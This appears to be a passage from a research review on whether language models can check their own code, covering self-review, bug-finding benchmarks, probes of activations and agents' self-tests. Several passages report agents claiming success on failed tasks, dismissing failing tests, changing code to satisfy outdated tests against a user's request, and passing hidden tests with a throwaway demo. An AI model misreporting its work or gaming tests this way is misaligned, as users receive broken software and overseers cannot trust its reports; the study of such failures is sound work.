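A model's judgment can also depend on who it is told wrote the answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues tested this outside code in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026). Models stopped preferring their own answers when they didn't know who had written them. Labelling an answer as the model's own raised its score, even if another source had produced it. If the same is true of code, a model may review its code more fairly in a new conversation than in the one where it wrote the code.

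### Reviewing and rewriting

Coding tools often ask a reviewer for a corrected program instead of a verdict. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 116 medium and hard LiveCodeBench problems. The reviewer saw the problem and the draft, could not run any code, and returned the draft either unchanged or revised.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before | Passed after | Drafts fixed | Drafts broken |
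|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

GPT-5.5 improved its own code considerably by reviewing it. A new draft would also be expected to pass 71.6% of the time, so reviewing worked better than starting again, unlike most repairs by the older open models. Some of the gains from review may not come from finding bugs. In one case, Claude got a GPT-5.5 draft to pass by removing formatting marks that had stopped the test software from reading it.

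Whether a review helps depends on how good the draft already is. If a share a of drafts pass, and the reviewer fixes a share f of the wrong ones and breaks a share b of the right ones, the pass rate changes by

(1 − a) × f − a × b

GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 wrong drafts, so f is 0.64, and broke 6 of its 83 correct ones, so b is 0.07. At those rates, review gains nothing when about 90% of drafts already pass. Above that level, the reviewer breaks more programs than it fixes, so a more accurate writer needs a reviewer that very rarely changes correct code.

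Claude's drafts were above that level to begin with, and when it reviewed them itself, it fixed as many as it broke. Claude also took more than twice as long as GPT-5.5 to write each draft. Xiang and colleagues suggest that it had already checked its code while reasoning, which would leave fewer errors to find on a second reading.

In some harmful reviews, the reviewer replaced a working design. On one problem about medians, GPT-5.5 discarded Claude's correct solution, which used a sorted list, and wrote a different one that failed. The researchers didn't count how often such rewrites happened. They suggest asking the reviewer to decide whether a change is necessary before writing any code.

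### Reviewers in 2026

Newer models are better at finding bugs in real projects. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, built CRBugBench from 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Agents reviewed the changes without knowing that each contained a bug, and listed their comments with the most serious first. The table averages the results for bugs that people found before accepting the change and bugs they found afterward.

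| Model | Comments per review | Bug in first comment | Bug in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.5 | 36% | 54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |

Opus 5 caught 24 percentage points more of the bugs in its first five comments than Opus 4.6, which came out about five months earlier, but only 6 points more in its first comment. It also wrote almost three times as many comments, so much of the progress came from reporting more possible bugs. The benchmark doesn't count how many of the other comments were false alarms. Every change in it contains a known bug, so it can't show whether a reviewer would approve a bug-free change.

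The agents could run code but rarely did (in 9.7% of Opus 5's steps and 6.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's), so these results mostly measure reading. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high if the changed lines alone were enough to reveal it. Larger changes were harder to review. Bug fixes were harder than new features, which matters for SWE-bench because its patches are often bug fixes. Some agents also trusted misleading comments or descriptions that came with the code.

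Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private repositories, where fewer bugs were visible in the changed lines. People presumably wrote most of the code in both sets, so neither result measures how well a model reviews its own work.

Finding bugs without a recent change to focus on is harder still. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) had ten models search 20 whole repositories and compared their findings with 2,457 bugs that the maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. The best run, by GPT-5.6 Sol, found 20.8% of them. Most of the other reports were still real bugs. A panel of models, asked to demonstrate each reported bug with a working example, confirmed about 85% overall, but only 64–73% of the reports from three of the ten models, including Claude Sonnet 5.

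The models reported more local errors, such as wrong arithmetic or comparisons, than the maintainers fixed. The maintainers more often fixed code that failed to handle a kind of input it was supposed to support. Such bugs are easy to overlook when reading because the lines that would handle the input are missing. Repeated searches by GPT-5.6 Luna overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes, even within the same type of bug. The same model is therefore likely to find many of the same bugs, and miss many of the same ones, if it reads the code again.

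## Why is checking code not much easier than writing it?

For many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but one multiplication confirms the answer 83 × 97. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PGS*, call this the asymmetry of verification and argue that it also holds for code. If so, a model that often writes wrong programs should still recognize most of them as wrong. But the reviewers tested by Gu and colleagues and by Kaddour and colleagues approved many failing programs.

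A factorization is a single output, but a program produces an output for every possible input, so calling the program correct is a claim about all of those outputs.

### One input or every input

One failing input proves that a program is wrong. For example, a sorting function that turns [2, 1, 2] into [1, 2] has lost an element. Proving that a function is right is much harder. Testing a function on every pair of 32-bit integers would take about 585 years at a billion pairs per second, and a function that accepts a list of any length has infinitely many possible inputs.

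A checker can reason about code instead of running it, but no procedure does this correctly for every program. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it eventually stops, and a perfect correctness checker could be used to do exactly that. For any program P, we can write a sorting function that runs P, ignores the result and then sorts its list properly. This function is correct exactly when P stops, so checking it would determine whether P stops.

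This result rules out a perfect checker for all programs, but a checker could still be very good on the programs that people and models write. The argument also suggests that the writer has a practical advantage, because a writer needs only one working program and can pick a simple, familiar design, while a checker has to understand whatever design it gets.

### When a check is easier to write than a solution

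He and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B, a smaller version of DeepSeek-R1, on 100 LiveCodeBench problems. They compared how often it solved a problem with how often it could write a valid check for that problem. A check is short code that tests a rule every correct output must follow. For a program that splits N into prime factors, the check can be the single line `assert math.prod(factors) == N`. A check counted as valid if it separated right solutions from wrong ones.

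| Difficulty | Problems | Solved | Valid check | Valid check after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 32 | 90.6% | 93.8% | 96.9% |
| Medium | 34 | 67.6% | 91.2% | 94.1% |
| Hard | 34 | 32.4% | 76.5% | 88.2% |
| All | 100 | 63.0% | 87.0% | 93.0% |

Filtering means throwing out any check that contradicts the example inputs and outputs in the problem description. Even without filtering, the model wrote valid checks for more than twice as many hard problems as it solved.

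This is good evidence that checking can be easier, but the model wasn't reviewing code. It wrote a rule, and a computer then ran the program and applied the rule to the outputs. Unlike the model, a reviewer who can't run code has to read the program and work out what it would do. So a model can be good at writing checks and still be poor at reviewing its own finished programs.

A rule can also be incomplete. For example, the rule that every factor must be prime accepts [2, 2] as a factorization of 12, although the correct answer is [2, 2, 3]. Whether a rule separates right from wrong solutions therefore depends on which wrong solutions it has to catch, and the 87% is not the chance that a program works if it passes. The full PGS system uses such rules to help a model repair its code. Adding them raised the pass rate on LiveCodeBench by only 1.3 percentage points, and filtering out bad rules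 raised it by another 3.1 points.

Some tasks have no simple rule of this kind. In one example in *PGS*, a program used a shortcut based on detecting cycles, and the check compared its results with a step-by-step simulation on small inputs. The comparison exposed the mistake, but the checker had to write a second solution to the same task, though it could be a slow one.

### Turning probabilities into verdicts

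Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a link between writing and checking. They turn a model into a checker without asking it to judge responses. The checker accepts a response if the model gives it a probability above 1/K and rejects it otherwise, where K is the smallest number of plausible but wrong responses that any prompt has.

The test for this checker is half valid and half wrong responses. The valid ones come from the training distribution, which the proof assumes to be free of errors. The wrong ones come uniformly at random from E_c, so every possible mistake is equally likely. If err_iiv is the checker's error rate on this test ("iiv" stands for "Is-It-Valid") and err is the chance that the model itself writes a wrong response, then

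err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max |V_c| / min |E_c| − δ

The fraction divides the largest number of valid responses for any prompt by the smallest number of wrong ones. It is small for a question about someone's birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures calibration as the gap between how often the model writes responses with a probability above 1/K and how often those responses occur in the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small in base models because a gap would leave training an easy way to lower the loss. Nakkiran and colleagues reason in much the same way. After post-training, δ can be large.

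Suppose a task has 10 valid programs, all equally common in the training text, and 1,000 wrong ones. The threshold is 0.001. The model has learned seven of the valid programs and gives each a probability of 0.10. It gives the other three 0.0005 each and divides the remaining 0.2985 equally among the wrong programs.

The checker wrongly rejects three of the ten valid programs and accepts no wrong ones, so its error rate on the test is half of 30%, or 0.15. The seven programs above the threshold have a total probability of 0.70 both in the model and in the training text, so δ is zero. The bound is 2 × 0.15 − 10/1,000 = 0.29, just below the model's actual error rate of 0.2985. Because the model is calibrated, it has to put about 30% of its probability on programs below the threshold, nearly all of which are wrong.

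The inequality also limits the checker's error rate to at most about half the writer's. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B failed on 37% of problems above, so a checker derived from it would be wrong at most 18.5% of the time if both corrections were negligible. Much of this twofold advantage comes from how easy it is to guess a yes-or-no answer. A coin flip is wrong only 50% of the time on this test, which by the same formula corresponds to a writer that is always wrong.

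The bigger limitation for code is that the test draws its wrong responses uniformly from all possible mistakes. Suppose the model instead gives each of the 10 valid programs a probability of 0.075 and one familiar bug 0.25. All 11 programs are above the threshold, so the checker accepts everything the model writes and is useless for reviewing its code. But the bug is only one of 1,000 equally likely mistakes in the test, so the checker's error rate there is just 0.0005. The bound therefore falls below zero, although the model writes the bug a quarter of the time.

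The theorem shows that a model whose probabilities poorly separate valid code from random mistakes must also write bad code. It doesn't show whether the model can recognize its own likely mistakes, which are the ones a reviewer has to find.

The correction terms can also make the bound useless for programs. A function with five variables and 100 possible names for each has ten billion valid versions. If another prompt in the same set asks for one short line and has only a million plausible wrong answers, the fraction is 10,000 and the bound falls far below zero.

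The theory fits better where code depends on an arbitrary fact, such as the name of an option in a little-used library. Kalai and colleagues use the theorem to show that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least about the share of them that appear only once in the training data. If a fifth appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. Rereading the code doesn't supply a missing name, so a checker has no advantage over the writer unless it can look the name up.

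### Misreading the task twice

A reviewer can also repeat the writer's misunderstanding of the task. Suppose a model misreads 10% of tasks and reviews its own code. If its two readings of each task were independent, it would misread only 1% of tasks both times, and review could catch most of the errors. But if it misreads the same tasks in the same way each time, review catches none of these errors. A model can also write tests based on the same wrong idea as its code, which He and colleagues call a "cycle of self-deception".

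Two earlier results suggest that models repeat their misreadings. In Dai and colleagues' work, models apparently still made the same mistakes when the tasks were translated into Chinese. Claude Opus 4.7 also fixed more of GPT-5.5's wrong drafts than GPT-5.5 did, although Claude was better at solving those problems in the first place.

Experiments that swap models give evidence against a large effect from shared misreadings, where a model misreads the problem the same way in the program and in the checks. In *PGS*, one model writes the program, and either another instance of it or a different model writes the checks. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-32B solved 64.4% of LiveCodeBench problems alone, 76.5% when it also wrote the checks, 74.9% with checks from Qwen2.5, and 76.1% with checks from Qwen3-30B. If shared misreadings were the main obstacle, using a different model should have helped more. But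 Qwen2.5 is a weaker model, which could hide some of the benefit, and the filtering may have removed many checks based on a misreading. Gu and colleagues also found no sign that models judged their own code less well than other models' code.

Some misreadings can't be detected from the prompt alone. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a question about phones, which a model answers for cellphones when the user meant landlines. A request for code can be ambiguous in the same way, and a reviewer who sees only the request and the program knows no more about what the user meant than the writer did.

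### Predicting what a program does

Another possible cause is that models make mistakes when they work out what code does. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025), in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, give an example from HumanEval. The task is to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero. A wrong program loops over `range(1, len(lst), 2)`, which visits the odd positions, so for the list [3, 4] it returns 0 instead of 3. Following the loop for one step shows the error, but CodeLlama-7B gave the wrong program a higher probability than the correct one, and its stated confidence didn't rank the correct one first either.

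Longer programs leave more room for error because small chances of a mistake at each step add up. This fits the findings of Thimmaiah and colleagues (2025) and Marinov and colleagues (2026) that models were worse at predicting what more complex or longer programs would do.

A program-repair experiment by He and colleagues provides indirect evidence. They collected many inputs on which a program failed and showed the model only one of them. Averaged across three models, the pass rate on easy LiveCodeBench problems rose by 13.2 percentage points over the first attempt when the model was shown the shortest input, and by 9.1 points when it was shown the longest. On hard problems, the gains were 4.0 and 2.2 points. Short inputs are easier to trace through the code, but they also leave less irrelevant text in the prompt, which could also explain the difference.

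Finding an input that exposes a bug is often harder than predicting what the code will do with it. A reviewer can choose short inputs and needs only one that fails, so poor prediction can't fully explain why checking is hard. Even a model that perfectly predicts what the Gregorian leap-year function returns has to think of trying a year such as 1900 to see that the function breaks the Julian rule. A model can also predict a program's behaviour correctly but misjudge what the task requires, as GPT-4 did with the program that ignored capital consonants.

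### A preference for probable text

Models may also judge code favourably because they assign it a high probability. The tests with swapped Python functions and the low scores for unusual code in *DevBench* suggest this, but neither compares the judges' verdicts with the probabilities they assign to the same code.

For each task, Ribeiro and Devanbu gave four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters a choice of four programs: the benchmark's reference solution and three failed attempts by other models. The table shows how often different scores selected the reference solution. A random choice would be right 25% of the time. The score in the last column uses the model's internal activations.

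| Model and benchmark | Mean log-probability | Written rating | "True" or "False" | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, BigCodeBench | 5.7% | 28.9% | 23.7% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, BigCodeBench | 5.0% | 38.0% | 41.1% | 54.4% |
| CodeLlama, BigCodeBench | 4.8% | 24.7% | 23.7% | 50.3% |
| OpenCoder, BigCodeBench | 6.4% | 24.5% | 27.3% | 56.3% |
| Mistral, HumanEval | 21.3% | 40.6% | 15.3% | 49.3% |
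| Qwen2.5-Coder, HumanEval | 36.8% | 7.0% | 6.7% | 60.7% |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | 21.3% | 28.9% | 26.5% | 41.4% |
| OpenCoder, HumanEval | 36.5% | 31.0% | 9.9% | 44.0% |

On BigCodeBench, the models gave a wrong program the highest probability about 95% of the time. One likely reason is that code from other language models resembles what these models would write themselves. The models' judgments were close to chance for three models and better than chance for Qwen. They would have been wrong just as often as the probabilities if they had simply followed them.

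On HumanEval, by contrast, Qwen's probabilities favored the reference solution more often than chance, while its judgments favored it only 7% of the time. A bias toward probable text may still influence judgments, since a model with both that bias and some ability to recognize correct code could score near chance. But these models' judgments clearly depended on other things too, perhaps including a bias against the short, dense style of some reference solutions.

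### Do activations hold more than the model states?

The last column of the table suggests that models have information about correctness that doesn't appear in their answers. A model computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each of its layers. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict something, such as whether the code is correct.

Ribeiro and Devanbu fitted their probe in four steps:

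1. They gave the model pairs of programs for the same task, one correct and one incorrect.
2. At each layer, they subtracted one program's activations at the last token from the other's.
3. They used a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, to find the direction in which these differences varied most.
4. They chose the layer that worked best on separate tasks, then scored new programs by how far their activations lay along that direction.

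The probe beat the model's probabilities and stated confidence in all eight rows. However, in both the fitting and test data, the correct program was always the reference solution and the wrong ones were always written by models. A probe that only detected the style of reference solutions would also have done well.

A second experiment avoids this problem, because each model had to rank ten of its own programs. On BigCodeBench, the probes fitted to that benchmark picked a working program slightly less often than a random choice did for all four models. For Mistral, the figures were 1.4% and 3.5%. On HumanEval, the results varied:

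| Model | Random choice | Mean log-probability | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 38.0% | 33.9% | 41.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 64.5% | 80.2% | 85.1% |
| CodeLlama | 35.5% | 39.7% | 35.5% |
| OpenCoder | 76.9% | 76.0% | 63.6% |

Probes fitted to a few simple tasks generated by another model did somewhat better and beat random choice in six of the eight combinations of model and benchmark. But few of the differences between ranking methods were statistically significant.

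Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, tested how much these results depend on the setup by trying 576 combinations of model, data, prompt, part of the text and way of computing the direction. The best setup for BigCodeBench picked the reference solution 71–77% of the time, but no setup was best on both BigCodeBench and HumanEval. Averaging the activations over the whole program worked better on BigCodeBench, while using only the last token worked better on HumanEval. The only choice that helped on both was computing the direction by subtracting the average activations of incorrect programs from those of correct ones, instead of using principal component analysis. *Model-Agnostic Correctness Assessment for LLM-Generated Code via Dynamic Internal Representation Selection* (2025) proposes selecting the activations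 dynamically instead of fixing the choice in advance.

Ribeiro and colleagues also fitted probes to pairs that differed by a single inserted bug, such as `a - b` in place of `a + b`. These probes were right on 83.3% of new BigCodeBench pairs of this kind. But they picked the reference solution over three failed attempts only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than chance, while probes fitted to the ordinary pairs averaged 56.7%. On HumanEval, the gap between the two kinds of probe was much smaller, with 47.6% for those fitted to inserted bugs and 52.8% for those fitted to ordinary pairs.

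Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that spotting a bug inserted into a known solution is a different ability from judging independently written programs. The BigCodeBench result may also have arisen because the ordinary probes had mostly learned to recognize reference solutions, since both programs in each new pair came from a reference solution. But adding buggy programs rewritten by another model left the result almost unchanged, at 19.0%, even though these pairs again compared a reference solution with model-written code. The smaller drop on HumanEval suggests that some of the signal there concerns the bug itself.

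### Finding the lines that need editing

Probes can also predict which lines of a program need editing. For each failing program by GPT-4o or Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* used o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet to find a repair that changed as little as possible, in one case a single `>=`. The probe was trained to predict which lines the repair changed. It reduces each token's activations to 32 numbers, keeps the largest value of each across a line, and turns the result into a probability that the line needs editing.

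After Platt scaling, the probe of Qwen's activations had a skill score of 0.33 for Qwen's lines, compared with 0.10 for the confidence Qwen wrote out for each line and 0.01 for its token probabilities. For GPT-4o's lines, the best probe scored 0.22, GPT-4o's written confidence scored 0.17 and its token probabilities scored 0.03. That probe also used Qwen's activations, because GPT-4o's aren't public. Its score therefore shows that another model's activations can help find GPT-4o's mistakes, but not what GPT-4o's own activations contain.

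These scores come from probes trained and tested on the same four sets of problems. Part of their skill may come from recognizing which set a line belongs to, since lines from harder sets need editing more often. So the researchers also tested each probe on a set it hadn't seen in training. The table shows skill scores for Qwen's lines, with the agreement between several of Qwen's samples for comparison. RepoCod contains functions from popular GitHub projects.

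| Test set | Written confidence | Probe of Qwen's activations | Agreement between samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| MBPP+ | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| RepoCod | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Probes of the model's activations were not clearly better than its written confidence on sets the probes hadn't been trained on. On such sets, probes of Qwen's activations scored between 0.00 and 0.08 for GPT-4o's lines. The extra information in activations therefore seems useful mainly when a probe has been trained on labelled mistakes in similar code. On the functions from real projects, Qwen's written confidence and its activations were both almost useless, but comparing several samples still gave some indication of which lines needed work.

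## Does running its own tests tell an agent whether its code works?

A coding agent can run its code and look at the output instead of predicting what the code will do. If it runs `is_leap_year(1900)` and gets `False`, that result doesn't depend on how confident the model is. This removes one weakness of reviewing code without running it, where a model can be wrong about what the code does.

An output reveals a bug only if someone knows what the output should have been. When an agent tests its own code, it picks the inputs, decides what each output should be and interprets any failure. If the model misunderstood the task when it wrote the code, the same misunderstanding can affect each of these decisions.

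### One misreading in the code and the test

Take the request for a computer game's calendar in which every fourth year has an extra day. An agent mistakes this for the ordinary leap-year rule and writes the Gregorian line. It then writes a self-test:

`assert is_leap_year(2024)`

`assert not is_leap_year(2023)`

`assert not is_leap_year(1900)`

All three checks pass, but the last one is wrong because every fourth year in the game has an extra day, including 1900. The agent picked an input that exposes the bug, but it based the expected output on the same misreading as the code. If the code had been right, this test would have failed, and the agent might have broken a working line while trying to fix it.

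*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which an agent interprets the specification, derives both the program and the tests from that interpretation, and stops when the program passes the tests. Passing is evidence that the program fits the agent's interpretation, which may not match the specification.

Seeing the code makes this worse. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that tests models wrote after faulty code had a fault-detection rate of 14%, significantly lower than tests written independently. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), models that saw buggy code wrote more tests that passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one. Only 2.98% of their tests exposed the bug by failing on the buggy version and passing on the fixed one.

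A test can also have the right expectation but check too little. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Behaviorally Adequate Test Generation from Software Requirements* (2026) measures this with mutants, which are copies of a program with small deliberate faults. The agent with the most passing tests produced a passing test for 82.8% of the requirements, but only 33.8% of its tests caught every mutant they should have. Of the tests that missed a mutant they should have caught, 77.9% ran a faulty line and still passed.

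Some self-tests don't specify an expected result. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) finds that agents working on SWE-bench Verified also use their test files to print values and inspect how a program behaves. This can help an agent understand unfamiliar code, but printing a value doesn't check it, so the model has to judge whether the value is right.

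Whole features can be missing without any self-test failing. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a program that passed all of its agent's tests but could at first build little beyond a simple C program. Trying it on real software exposed missing features that took about another week to add. An agent's version of `less`, a tool for viewing text, read eleven command-line options but never used them.

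### Ten agents and their self-tests

In *FEATUREARC*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared the self-tests of ten coding agents with hidden tests. They used 73 tasks with 263 stages in total. Each task follows one feature through 2 to 10 stages taken from a real project's history. In one task, the first stage adds a command that starts a run, the second adds one that also waits for the run to finish, and the third adds support for files. The median stage changed 426 lines of source code in the original project.

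For each stage, the agent received the requirements along with the names, parameters and error messages it had to use. It could run any tests it chose. Hidden tests then checked the code, but the agent never learned the results, and the next stage started from the code as the agent had left it.

The agents passed 62.7% of first stages, but the whole feature worked at the end in 28.5% of runs. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with 83.6% and 49.3% respectively. The table shows how often a stage passed the hidden tests for its new behaviour, depending on whether the agent's last self-test had passed or failed.

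| Agent | Last self-test passed | Last self-test failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.6% | 68.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 54.5% | 46.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59.0% | 51.0% |
| Hunyuan 4 Preview | 52.6% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.9% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.5% | 32.4% |
| All ten agents | 52.7% | 45.2% |

A passing self-test raised the chance of success by about 2 percentage points over the 50.4% pass rate for all stages. When agents were compared on the same stage of the same task, 52.9% succeeded after a passing self-test and 47.9% after a failing one, a gap of 5 points. In the pooled figures, among stages with a clear final result, about 86% of the working ones and 82% of the broken ones ended on a passing self-test, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.52.

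The tests may still have helped. Agents tend to keep working until their tests pass, so the bugs left in the final code are mostly ones the tests couldn't detect. FeatureArc can't show how many bugs the agents found and fixed through testing, because it has no group of agents that were forbidden to test.

The state of the earlier code was much more informative. The next stage passed 70.2% of the time after a stage that had passed, but only 22.6% of the time after one that had failed. These figures were barely higher when the self-test passed, at 71.3% and 24.5%.

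In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent didn't notice the earlier error. Agents noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them, so detection was a much bigger obstacle than repair. Three models labeled whether the agent had noticed an error, and their labels matched a human check on 56 of 60 stages.

Agents also tended to dismiss failures. In 321 (87.5%) of the 367 stages that ended on a failing self-test, the agent said the failure was unrelated or predated its changes. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code it had started from, but it did so in only 23 of the 321. Many of the dismissals may have been right, since 45.2% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests.

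The coverage of the self-tests was more informative than whether they passed. On the same stage of the same task, agents whose tests exercised every listed requirement succeeded 50.4% of the time, compared with 38.5% for agents whose tests exercised only some. A test can still cover a requirement and have the wrong expected output.

Wang and colleagues checked whether the hidden tests demanded things nobody had asked for. They examined 60 stages where the agent's self-tests had covered every requirement and passed, the preceding stage had not failed, and the hidden tests still failed. For each stage, the first author looked for the basis of the first failing expectation. A specification stated it explicitly in 34 cases, it followed from the specifications in 12, and it followed from the existing code in the other 14. A second, independent reader would have made this check stronger.

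### Other evidence on passing and failing self-tests

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, found an equally weak signal with sequences of 20 requests. In a sample of 300 wrong and 300 correct submissions from five models, the last test run had passed for 78% of the wrong ones and 73% of the correct ones, a difference small enough to be chance. In at least 43 of the 300 wrong submissions, the agent's test output had named a test that later failed in the hidden grading, and the agent submitted the code anyway.

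Their hidden tests are less reliable than FeatureArc's. The main experiment had 4,787 failures. A model re-examined 1,733 doubtful ones and attributed 795, about a sixth of all failures, to tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it.

One of their cases shows how an agent can misinterpret a test failure even after checking it. The user had earlier asked Claude Fable 5 to write a name followed by a space and a bracket, without a colon, but some of the project's old tests still required the colon. In a new conversation with no record of that request, the agent saw these tests fail and confirmed that they had already failed before its latest change. It then added the colon to make them pass, which broke the behaviour the user had explicitly requested.

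A passing self-test is better evidence when the agent happens to run the right tests. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines the first passing self-test in 893 runs of the open model Qwen3.6-27B. When the agent had run the file or module containing the hidden tests, its patch passed them 72% of the time. The rate was 60% both when it had run other tests from the project and when it had only run a script of its own. Most agents can't know which file contains the hidden tests.

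### A patch in every run

Agents often submit finished-looking work even when they fail. Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and compared how often they submitted a patch with how often the patch resolved the issue, meaning it passed the project's tests.

| Model | Submitted a patch | Resolved the issue |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
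| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs and resolved the issue in 44% of them. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed. The five failed patches for each of these tasks were much more alike than patches for unrelated tasks, so running the agent again and comparing results would have given false reassurance.

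In one task, the astronomy library Astropy silently converted a certain kind of array, and the right fix was to delete the four lines responsible. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and added a warning, and GPT-5 misread the task in the same way. A self-test that checked for the warning would have passed even though the fix was wrong.

The agents had been asked for a patch, so submitting one doesn't show that they were confident in it. Some of the failures may also be due to faulty tests, since OpenAI found flaws in this benchmark.

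Mehta also tested whether agents leave correct code alone. For ten of the tasks, he applied the official fix first and then gave the agent the original bug report. Running the example from the report would have shown that the bug was gone. Agents still submitted changes in 60–90% of runs, depending on the model. GPT-5 was the only one that often submitted nothing, in 40% of its runs. Mehta counted any change as a mistake, even a harmless one, so the results don't show how often the agents broke something.

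Telling GPT-5 to write and run a failing test before editing anything didn't help overall. The model resolved 44.0% of runs with this instruction and 44.4% without it. The resolution rate rose by 4 to 6 points on three of the five projects and fell by 8 to 10 points on the other two, where writing the test may have used up effort on hard tasks. If the agent has misunderstood the issue, a test it writes first is likely to contain the same misunderstanding.

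### When the code runs but the result is wrong

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) gave a coding agent 20 tasks in Odoo, a program that companies use to manage orders, stock and staff. The agent, powered by GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote scripts for tasks such as filling two orders for office chairs while staying within a budget and meeting a minimum profit margin. It did well on simple tasks and worse as the number of constraints grew, but it almost always reported success.

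One task allowed orders only from American vendors. The database listed each vendor's country, but the agent's script searched the vendors' names for words such as "American" or "Northern". The script ran without an error. In another task, the agent had to dispose of circuit boards damaged by condensation. It assumed they were in a fridge, searched the database for a fridge, found nothing and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away.

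Ivanov and colleagues point out that a misspelled field name causes an immediate error message, so the agent can fix it, but Odoo shows no error when the agent breaks a company policy or chooses an expensive supplier. They suggest that training on code, which usually rewards working scripts and passing tests, may also teach models to treat a script that runs as a finished task. They don't test that explanation or give an exact count of the false reports.

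### Failures supplied from outside

Cuadron and Gupta tested how much it helps to tell an agent that its code is wrong. After a submission failed the hidden tests, they sent the agent a short message saying that external verification had failed and let it try once to repair the code. Five models repaired between 29% and 45% of their failures. After a successful repair, the next request failed 3–12% of the time, compared with 23–31% when the error remained. Restarting the agent on the same code without the message didn't help.

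More specific feedback worked better. GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 repaired about 30% of their failures after one bare message and 54–59% after up to eight. One message naming the failing tests led to about as many repairs as three bare messages.

When ten agents received the bare message after every failed request, the share of 20-request sequences that worked at the end rose from 51% to 59% on average. But the repairs also added 3 to 9 percentage points to the share of sequences in which agents broke working behaviour. When a false alarm led an agent to try to repair code that was already correct, the code stayed correct about 98% of the time.

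*Looping Is Not Reliability* (Gao, Yang and Yang, 2026) compared ways of deciding when a model should stop revising its code. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, revised faulty solutions to 30 HumanEval problems three times each under different kinds of feedback, for 900 runs in total. If the first version that the model declared finished was accepted, nearly every run gave an answer, but 29.5% of the accepted programs were wrong. Requiring the program to also pass a set of visible tests lowered the error rate to 2.4%, and 79.7% of runs still ended with an accepted program.

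That is a very large improvement, but the visible and hidden tests came from the same benchmark and probably resembled each other more than a user's tests resemble real use. With only 30 problems, the true error rate with the visible tests could plausibly be from 0% to about 8%.

Gao and colleagues also gave models the same frozen programs with different feedback, which separates the effect of the feedback from the quality of the starting code. Each condition had 135 attempts.

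| Starting program and feedback | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong program, repaired with a current test report | 113 | 120 |
| Wrong program, repaired with no test result | 97 | 126 |
| Correct program, broken after a current test report | 5 | 4 |
| Correct program, broken after an outdated failure report | 12 | 34 |

Real feedback seemed to help the smaller model repair code but not the larger one, which could apparently find most of these simple bugs without it. Outdated feedback clearly hurt the larger model. In one task, a function had to shift letters by 4 places, and an earlier version had shifted them by 12. When the 7B model received the failure report for the old version, it changed the correct 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. A test result is only useful if it comes from the current version of the code.

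An agent can also end up working to pass outside tests instead of building the software the user wanted. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents that could consult the hidden tests while working passed them with a throwaway demo and left the library they were asked to write unused or missing. Without access to those tests, the agents built too little of the library. Passing outside tests is better evidence that the code works if the agent couldn't adjust its code to them.

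### Tests written separately

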